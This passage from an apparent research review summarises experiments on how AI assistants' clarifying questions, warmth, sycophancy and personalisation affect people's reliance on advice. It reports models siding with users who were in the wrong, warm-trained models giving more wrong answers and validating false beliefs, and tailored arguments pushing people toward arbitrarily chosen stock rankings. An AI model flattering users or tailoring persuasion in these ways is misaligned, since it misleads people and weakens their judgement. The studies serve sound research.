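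Better questions could have fixed only part of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation. Missing information probably explains much of that drop. A larger drop followed, from around 69% to under 35%, because users often left relevant conditions the model had mentioned out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were 39% correct, so users were only slightly better than random at picking out the good suggestions.

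Bean and colleagues scored people's decisions but didn't vary how many questions the models asked, so their trial can't show that more questions would have led to better choices. They also collected their data in 2024. Current models are much more capable, but no model can take account of a symptom that the user hasn't mentioned.

### Whether people like being asked

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a health assistant that asks users more questions, which Google researchers developed over three rounds of interviews with people who had health questions of their own. In the first round, 8 of 10 participants preferred a prototype that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. In the second, only 1 of 10 directly answered the assistant's questions. The assistant's replies were long, the questions sometimes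 appeared in the middle of them, and one participant thought they were "rhetorical questions". The final version, the Wayfinding AI, therefore keeps its questions in the main column and shows its best answer so far in a second column.

In the main comparison, 130 people discussed their own health question with the Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fitted their situation and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal or which assistant they would choose for a future topic.

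These ratings don't show whether anyone made a better decision. The researchers told participants not to treat the information as advice or act on it, and they didn't test what people had understood. The two assistants also had different layouts, so the second column may partly explain the ratings.

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, found a similar preference when people asked for one-page documents. After answering the assistant's follow-up questions, users tended to prefer a document based on their answers over one based only on their original request. They also benefited more from questions that made them think than from those that only gathered information.

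*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of voice search in which being asked clarifying questions improved users' experience even when the system performed no better.

### Good questions and bad ones

In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (2022), Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for information on topics such as Bellevue, a city in Washington State. A good clarifying question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by a list of places to click on. A bad one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the bad ones.

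| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Correct results saved per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 |
| Only bad ones | 3.00 | 2.17 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.58 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.96 |

Bad questions made people less satisfied than no questions. A good question later in the session helped a little but didn't fully make up for a bad one at the start. People who saw only good questions found correct results about a fifth faster than the no-question group, while those who got a question of some kind with every search were about a fifth slower. These figures are rough because there were so few searchers, and the differences from the no-question group in the number of correct results were not statistically significant.

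Unlike the Google study, this one counted something that users achieved. However, people using a search engine have to judge a page of results for themselves, whereas a chatbot usually gives them one worked-out recommendation, so more depends on whether they check it.

### Asking, and then checking less

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how clarifying questions affect that checking. They recruited 180 people online, about half of whom used generative AI every day. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock installed, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment in Chicago, buying a car, and arranging dinner for a group of friends.

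Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one part of the smart lock decision, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer either to install it themselves or to have someone else do it. The list of requirements stayed on the screen while participants read the assistant's answer, and they were instructed to check the answer against it.

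Half the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each about a preference left open in one part of the decision, and then got an answer that followed their choices. The assistant asked nothing about the third part.

Each participant saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty answer about the lock might meet the user's wish to fit it herself but say that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could accept an answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted to change and write what they would ask the assistant.

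The researchers chose broken requirements because people rarely spotted other errors. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% |
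| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

After answering clarifying questions, people accepted more of the assistant's answers, both correct and faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were about as good at telling correct answers from faulty ones either way. Ben, in the first section, similarly accepted more advice after his assistant became more pleasant but was no better at judging it.

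They also spent an estimated 23% less time reviewing the answers. This estimate comes from a statistical model that reduces the influence of a few very slow readers, who inflate the averages in the table. They reviewed correct answers faster as well, so the difference wasn't just due to the other group spending longer on errors. They opened sources for 37% of answers, compared with 46% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

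General trust in the assistant, measured with three questionnaire items, did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet 81% of the people who were asked questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more. They may have trusted that answer more without changing their view of the assistant. A 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues cite, found that clarifying questions can raise trust in the system but also require more mental effort. Measuring only general trust in this experiment would have missed a substantial change in behaviour.

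People who got clarifying questions accepted more faulty answers than people who didn't, mostly when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. In those cases they accepted the answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about and 39% in the group that got no questions. People were also less likely to name the broken requirement in their comments if it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%).

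People didn't always correct the errors they noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. When participants said they had noticed the specific problem, they had still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. When they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had kept it 90% of the time, compared with 92% when they had noticed nothing. Because participants answered after hearing the explanation, hindsight may have biased some of their answers.

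### Why people check less

Zheng and colleagues explain the result with grounding, an idea from research on human conversation. Grounding, as Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described it in 1991, is how people use questions, replies and acknowledgements to establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. If a waiter asks how you'd like your steak and repeats "medium rare", you stop thinking about it and don't usually ask him to confirm that he has also remembered your allergy.

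The smart-lock conversation works in a similar way. The assistant asks who will fit the lock, the user says she will, and the answer begins with instructions for fitting it herself. She can see that the assistant understood her, so installation feels settled. But they only settled who would do the work, and she still needs to check whether the parts will arrive in time.

This account fits several of the findings. People who answered questions felt better understood, had fewer requirements to keep track of and saw less need to double-check. The account also explains why they overlooked errors mainly in the parts they had discussed, and why their general trust in the assistant could stay the same.

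Personalisation could also explain much of this. A user may read a paragraph that follows her own choice less critically because it looks like a careful response to her needs, whether or not a conversation came before it. In the experiment, the assistant had personalised the same parts that people had discussed, so the two explanations predict the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues think both contributed. To separate them, researchers could collect some people's preferences in a form days earlier, then give them equally personalised answers without asking anything in the chat.

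Familiarity may also account for some of the time saved, since someone who has just considered fitting a lock herself will read about it more quickly. But it doesn't easily explain why she would accept a bracket that arrives a week late.

### How much of the effect is overreliance

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers that followed questions were better. Without questions, the assistant picked one of two options at random for each of the three parts of the answer. If a participant had a preference in every part, the answer had a one in eight chance of matching all three. After two questions, two parts were certain to match, so the chance rose to one in two. Participants requested changes based on personal taste for 11% of answers, down from 19%.

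This makes the figures for correct answers hard to interpret. A participant who rejected a correct answer because she wanted someone else to fit the lock hadn't made a mistake, so Zheng and colleagues don't call such rejections underreliance. The rise from 61% to 76% may have occurred because people were less suspicious of correct answers, because the answers suited them better, or both.

Taste also complicates the comparison of 60% with 43%. Participants had an extra reason to reject the part without a question, because it matched their preference only half the time. But they were also less likely to mention a missed deadline in the parts they had discussed, which taste alone wouldn't explain. This suggests that they looked less closely at those parts or minded less about what they found there.

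The researchers wrote the questions and answers in advance, with the help of language models. This let them control the length of each answer and plant exactly one error, but it made the exchange less like a real conversation. Participants sent a fixed request instead of writing their own. They never received a reply to their comments, so the study can't show how many errors they would eventually have corrected. They also had no real need for the answers, such as a lock to install or a dinner to attend, and might have read more carefully if they had. But real users seldom have a list of their requirements beside the answer and instructions to check it, so they could miss more errors.

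Participants rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. A clumsy question might not have the same effect, because it would give the user little reason to feel understood. If so, developers who improve their assistants' questions may also be making users less careful.

### When asking pays

Developers have to decide when an assistant should ask a question. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) treats this as a balance between the burden on the user and how well the result represents her preferences. Because people's preferences are often correlated, an assistant can infer some of them instead of asking about everything. The results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers should also consider how carefully the user will check the assistant's answer.

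A rough calculation from their figures shows that whether clarifying questions help overall depends on how much harm faulty answers do. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are faulty. If asking raises acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, users will accept 12 more correct answers and 2.6 more faulty ones. Asking helps overall if accepting a faulty answer does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. If it does five times as much harm, asking is slightly harmful overall, because the added harm is 13 units and the added benefit is 12.

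More generally, let *c* be the cost of accepting a faulty answer, measured in multiples of the gain from accepting a correct one. Asking pays as long as the share of faulty answers is below

$$p^* = \frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.13\,c}$$

The table gives this break-even share for three values of *c*. Instead of the 13-point rise, the last two columns use the separate rises for errors where the assistant had asked a question (21 points, from 39% to 60%) and errors where it hadn't (4 points, from 39% to 43%).

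| Cost of accepting a faulty answer | Break-even share, all errors | If errors are in parts the assistant asked about | If errors are in other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 54% | 42% | 79% |
| 5 times the gain | 19% | 13% | 43% |
| 10 times the gain | 10% | 7% | 27% |

Rejecting a good suggestion and accepting a bad one will often do unequal harm. A user who rejects a good plan for a smart lock may lose only the minute it takes to send another message. If she accepts a plan whose parts arrive late, the neighbour who agreed to look after her cat may be unable to get in. For a restaurant suggestion, the difference might be much smaller.

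The calculation assumes that the effects stay the same whatever the share of faulty answers. In the experiment two thirds were faulty, and people who meet errors less often may check less to begin with. The calculation also counts every rejection of a correct answer as a loss, although some were a matter of taste, and it leaves out the effort of answering questions and the time saved on reading. The percentages are uncertain too. Given the number of answers in each group, a rough 95% interval is about 2 to 28 points for the 15-point gain and about 3 to 23 points for the 13-point loss. The break-even shares are therefore only an illustration and aren't reliable enough for a developer to use as thresholds.

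The most important assumption is that clarifying questions don't make the answers more accurate. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors in advance, but the usual reason for asking is to prevent errors. Suppose 30% of answers are faulty without questions, and accepting a faulty answer does five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, asking would leave users better off if it brought the share of faulty answers below about 27%. Asking whether a headache came on suddenly could easily improve an assistant's answers by that much, but asking whether a user would rather fit a lock themselves may not make its answer about the delivery date any more accurate.

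An assistant could also do some of the checking that its users neglect. It has a record of what it asked about, so it could check those parts of its answer against the user's requirements before replying. Zheng and colleagues suggest this, as well as asking the user to compare the plan with her requirements after she receives it. The section "Tests of safeguards against misplaced reliance" covers questions like this one, which are meant to make people think about an answer.

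## Experiments on warm, chatty and agreeable assistants

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked an answer less carefully after the assistant had asked about their preferences, perhaps because they felt understood. Warmth, meaning a friendly manner such as greetings, praise and small talk, might have a similar effect without any questions. It often comes with sycophancy, but an assistant can have either one without the other.

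Warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. Suppose a user plans to drive through the night to her cousin's wedding after a full day at work. The reply "How lovely that you'll be there! Please don't do that drive without sleep, though" is warm but disagrees with her plan, while "Driving overnight is a reasonable plan" is sycophantic in a neutral tone. Praise such as "What a thoughtful plan!" is harder to classify because it is both friendly and a favorable assessment of the plan. To find out which of the two affects people's decisions, researchers have to vary either the assistant's tone or its assessment while keeping the other the same.

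### False health claims in a chatty style

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) found that people judged false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and got an answer containing false information, written in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to a Penn State University article (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

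Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. This assumption normally makes people a little wary of a machine's advice. A chatty reply doesn't seem to come from such a machine, so the wariness fades. They varied the chattiness but not the heuristic, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that chattiness raised trust.

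They also tested whether a warning or a chance to verify the answer would help. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two other groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. One of these groups had to click it to continue, while for the other it was optional. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half did when it was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

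Every answer was false, so any extra trust was misplaced, but the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more trusting of both. Participants also read and rated only one reply, and didn't have to make any decisions.

### Warmth when a web search is one click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the other half had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could look things up using a button on each page that opened a Google search, or any other source they liked. A browser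 extension recorded the pages they visited.

The researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, but the chatbot answered "the malaria mosquito".

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But the researchers measured trust after the task, so it may partly reflect participants' experience with the six questions.

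When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about two thirds of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase in the odds could be anything from 8% to almost fourfold. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, or on how many questions they got right overall.

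Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers, but it increased agreement with right answers nearly as much, raising the odds by a factor of 1.9. The increase for right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers), which is a poor reason to treat the two results as different. A simpler reading is that warmth made people more inclined to accept whatever the chatbot told them, as happened to Ben in the first section. This would also explain why overall accuracy didn't change, since the chatbot was right exactly half the time. Whether warmth helps or harms such users would then depend on whether the assistant is usually right.

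People who looked things up on more non-AI websites were no more accurate, probably because websites disagree on those questions. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but not especially on the questions they used those tools for, which suggests that they differed from the other participants in some other way.

Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those gave its cheerfulness as a reason not to. If warmth influenced the others, they didn't notice or mention it. The sample may be unusual, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so a bigger contrast might have had a bigger effect.

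### Agreement about personal conflicts

The users in both of these experiments had no stake in the answer being true, whereas people who ask for advice about a quarrel usually do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models side with the user in such cases. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. Eleven models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case where someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

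Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of this chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

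Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
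| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, as one would expect given that people already had an opinion about it, but they were still large for a single conversation. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the assistant's reply was disapproving, compared with 50% after an approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

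Participants preferred the approving replies. In the first and third experiments, they rated the approving AI 6% to 8% higher for competence and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

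The study compared approval only with disapproval, so it can't show how either would compare with a neutral reply or with no advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem if one accepts Reddit's verdict. The researchers measured only ratings and messages written for the study, and didn't follow up to see who apologised.

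### Separating tone from agreement

The first of these experiments also varied tone, so its results can separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy. Half of the approving replies and half of the disapproving ones sounded like a close friend, and the rest sounded like a machine. Agreement had a large effect on how right people thought they had been and on their willingness to repair the relationship, while tone had no significant effect on either. This suggests that when people seek advice about their own conduct, agreement affects them far more than friendliness does, so making a sycophantic assistant sound colder would probably not make it safer.

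Tone seems to matter more for factual questions than for personal conflicts. In the studies by Liao and Sundar and by Yazan and colleagues, most users probably had no strong opinion about the question, so they had little to judge by except the answer and how it sounded. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister already has plenty of opinions, and she mainly learns from the reply whether the assistant agrees with her.

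Warmth can make sycophancy less effective at building trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced view. Moving towards the user's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but it made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. Sun and Wang suggest that praise and agreement together start to look like a strategy. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity less if the reply was also warm. Users may therefore find it harder to notice sycophancy when an assistant agrees with them in a neutral tone than when it also praises them.

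Two studies also suggest that people don't always find more sycophancy more appealing. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found critical replies the least warm, but beyond a certain point, more validation made replies seem warmer only in conflicts within personal relationships. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, but rated it more favourably if they found it excited.

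Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared sycophantic assistants with an ordinary one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, two versions were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 82% for the objective version, 60% for the ordinary one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

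In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. This suggests that the trust ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may reflect reduced trust in the disapproving AI more than added trust in the approving one. However, the ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one set of test questions, compared with 55% for the objective version.

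The sycophantic versions also did no visible harm. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, though people who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their views. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed moderate differences. Sycophancy was also less likely to affect people in these tasks, because most people have already heard the arguments about plastic bags, and the email writers had to ask for feedback at least twice whichever version they used.

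### What training for warmth does to the answers

Yazan and colleagues prepared their chatbot's answers in advance, so they could make it sound warmer without changing which answers it gave. Developers can't do this so easily. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

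The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will confirm that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". The gap between the warm models and the originals depended on what else the user's message contained.

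| What the user's message adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge, and all five did on tests of mathematics. The drop in accuracy therefore wasn't simply a loss of general ability, and a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss it. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the drop. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so warmth seems to be responsible rather than the extra training. This may be because people who are being kind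 often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns to write like them also learns to avoid contradiction.

Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, led to smaller and less consistent losses. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies may use more sophisticated training. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm causes these losses.

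They tested only the models' answers, not what people did with them. A rough calculation with Ana and Ben shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose that the training that made their assistant more pleasant also lowered its accuracy from 80% to 73%, and that they accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as after it became more pleasant. Ben would then make about 68 correct decisions out of 100, the same as before the assistant changed, and Ana would make about 82, ten fewer than before. All these numbers are invented except the seven-point drop in accuracy. An experiment that holds the answers constant would miss such a drop, so it can make warmth look less harmful than it is.

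### The case for warmth

Warmth may also help users by encouraging them to disclose more. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, users often left out symptoms that the model needed, and people might be more willing to mention a drinking habit or a missed dose to an assistant that seems kind. If so, a warm assistant could give better advice than an equally capable cold one because it would have more information.

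The evidence covered here supports this only indirectly. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that users disclose more to AI than to other people, but that research doesn't compare warm assistants with cold ones. None of the experiments above measured how much users disclosed. Yazan and colleagues couldn't have found such a benefit even if it exists, because their chatbot answered trivia questions, which require no information about the user.

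Bean and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much a warm manner could help if it led users to disclose more. Their models mentioned a relevant condition 22 to 29 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. If missing information caused most of that drop, a warm manner that recovered a third of it would roughly offset the 7.4-point loss in accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. The two studies used different tasks, so this compares only the size of the effects. It is also a little optimistic, because some people would also disclose that they are sad or frightened, and the warm models made the most additional errors when users mentioned sadness.

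Another argument for warmth is that people have to be willing to use the assistant. Naveed and Fain's objective version was the most accurate under pressure, but its users were the least satisfied. If they went back to a more agreeable assistant, they would not benefit from that accuracy. These were short encounters, though, and people may come to value a frank adviser over time, or grow attached to a friendly one. "Trials that follow users for days or weeks" covers a month-long study of assistants that seek a relationship with the user. Warmth may also work differently when the advice is tailored to the person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examines this combination and is covered in "Experiments on personalised advice".

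A doctor can be kind to a patient and still tell him he is wrong about his medication. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of this kind of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

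## Experiments on personalised advice

The warm assistants in the previous section were friendly to everyone in much the same way. An assistant can also adapt to the individual user. Style-based personalisation fits the assistant's manner of speaking to the user's personality without changing the content. Context-based personalisation fits the content or framing of the advice to facts about the user, such as her values, job or past conversations.

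An assistant that recommends a fixed-rate mortgage can personalise its advice by style or by context. With style-based personalisation, it might be chatty with an outgoing user and brief with a reserved one. With context-based personalisation, it might tell a teacher that steady payments suit a steady salary, and tell a new father that fixed payments will help when his other expenses are unpredictable.

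### Three stocks and two kinds of tailoring

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested the two kinds separately. The researchers asked 240 US adults who had invested in shares before to rank three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. For each company, participants saw price charts, financial figures, an argument for investing and an argument against. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company and how confident they were in their ranking.

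Participants then discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which argued for a particular ranking. The researchers had chosen that ranking in advance by rotating through all six possible orders, regardless of what the participant thought. After the chat, participants ranked and rated the stocks again. Only at the end did the researchers reveal how they had chosen the model's ranking.

The model followed the same six steps in every conversation. It gave its ranking, defended its top choice with figures, compared its first choice with its second, compared its second with its third, restated the ranking in terms of finances, growth and risk, and summed up. It could use only facts that participants could also see.

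The tailoring differed between four groups of 60 people: one got style-based personalisation, one got context-based personalisation, one got both and one got neither. Style-based personalisation matched the length, punctuation and tone of the replies to the participant's answers on a personality questionnaire, so a very outgoing person got exclamation marks and emojis. Context-based personalisation required every reply to connect its argument to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as her job, age, income or household. The model also had information about which values mattered most to her, so someone who prized stability might read that she would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". In all four groups, the model received the participant's first ranking and her reasons for it.

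To measure how far people moved, Rahman and colleagues added up the number of places by which each stock's position differed between two rankings. If a participant ranks the stocks B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off and the distance is 2. With three stocks, the distance is always 0, 2 or 4. Movement toward the AI is the distance before the chat minus the distance after it:

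$$\text{movement} = F(r_1, a) - F(r_2, a)$$

Here *F* is the distance, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the participant's first and second rankings, and *a* is the AI's ranking. If our participant adopts the AI's ranking, her movement is 2 − 0 = 2.

| Measure | Without context | With context | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
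| Total change in ranking (0 to 4) | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| Movement toward the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Rise in likelihood of investing in the AI's top stock (points out of 100) | 16.0 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| "The AI's ranking was right" (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

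Context-based personalisation made people much more likely to change their ranking. It also about doubled the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Among the 205 people who initially disagreed with the AI, the average fraction of the distance to its ranking that they covered rose from 0.36 to 0.58. This fraction is the equivalent of the weight of advice for rankings. Personalisation added 0.70 places of change per person, but only 0.50 of those brought people closer to the AI's ranking.

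Style-based personalisation had no clear effect. More people changed their rankings with it than without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and their final rankings were no closer to the AI's. The two kinds of tailoring also showed no sign of strengthening or weakening each other's effects.

Even with neither kind, 26.7% of people changed their ranking. Everyone talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their ranking after just looking at the stocks again.

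### What people noticed

When the assistant used facts about them (context-based personalisation), participants' agreement that it had tailored its advice to them rose from 3.4 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more influenced. But there was no detectable change in their ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and quality, or in their willingness to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, by contrast, the replies that made people surer of themselves also increased their trust.

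With 240 people, the experiment could have missed small changes in these ratings. A follow-up analysis suggested that most of the changes were smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, but it did not show whether people liked the tailored assistant slightly less.

People who disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest toward it, even though they were less inclined to think its ranking was right. But they started further away, and covered about the same fraction of the distance as people who had disagreed less. People who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced investors and experts did (5.1 against 4.3 out of 7), but there was no reliable sign that tailoring worked better on them.

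Participants noticed the style much less than the context, so the comparison between the two isn't entirely fair. Their ratings of how well the assistant matched their way of communicating rose by only half a point, from 4.7 to 5.2. A more noticeable style might have had a larger effect, and so might a style that users had time to get used to. Only the longer studies in "Trials that follow users for days or weeks" could detect the second effect.

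Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, also found little benefit from matching personalities. They had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with an assistant that was either extroverted or introverted and argued for or against. Introverts found the introverted assistant less trustworthy and competent than the extroverted one. Sharing the user's opinion had a much larger effect, making the assistant seem more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. But as Rahman and colleagues point out, the assistants that shared people's opinions changed those opinions the least, presumably because there was less to change.

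### Why movement toward the AI is neither a gain nor a loss

Ranking these stocks is a preference-sensitive decision, since a case can be made for any order. Suppose a participant is 60, lives alone and wants her savings to be safe. If the rotation gives the assistant a ranking with the steadiest company first, it can tell her that someone close to retirement needs stability. If the riskiest company is first, it can tell her that with only herself to provide for, she can wait for growth. Both arguments use true facts about her. Following the first brings her closer to what she wants and following the second takes her further away, but the experiment records both as the same movement toward the AI.

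Because the researchers rotated the AI's ranking, its recommending a stock to a participant was no evidence that the stock suited her. If she had thought carefully about her first ranking, moving it toward one chosen by rotation would tend to make it fit her worse. If she had ranked the stocks in a hurry, going through the arguments again could have improved her ranking. Her confidence doesn't show which happened, since people became more confident on average with or without tailoring.

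To judge the decisions, the researchers would have had to score both rankings against each participant's own aims. They asked participants about their general values but used the answers only to tailor the arguments.

An ordinary assistant might choose its recommendation based on what it knows about the user. A tailored argument would then help her see why the recommendation suits her. The experiment shows that tailored arguments also work when the recommendation has nothing to do with her. This matters if a sponsor picks the recommendation, a case covered in "Experiments with assistants that promote someone else's interest".

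### When tailoring made an assistant less persuasive

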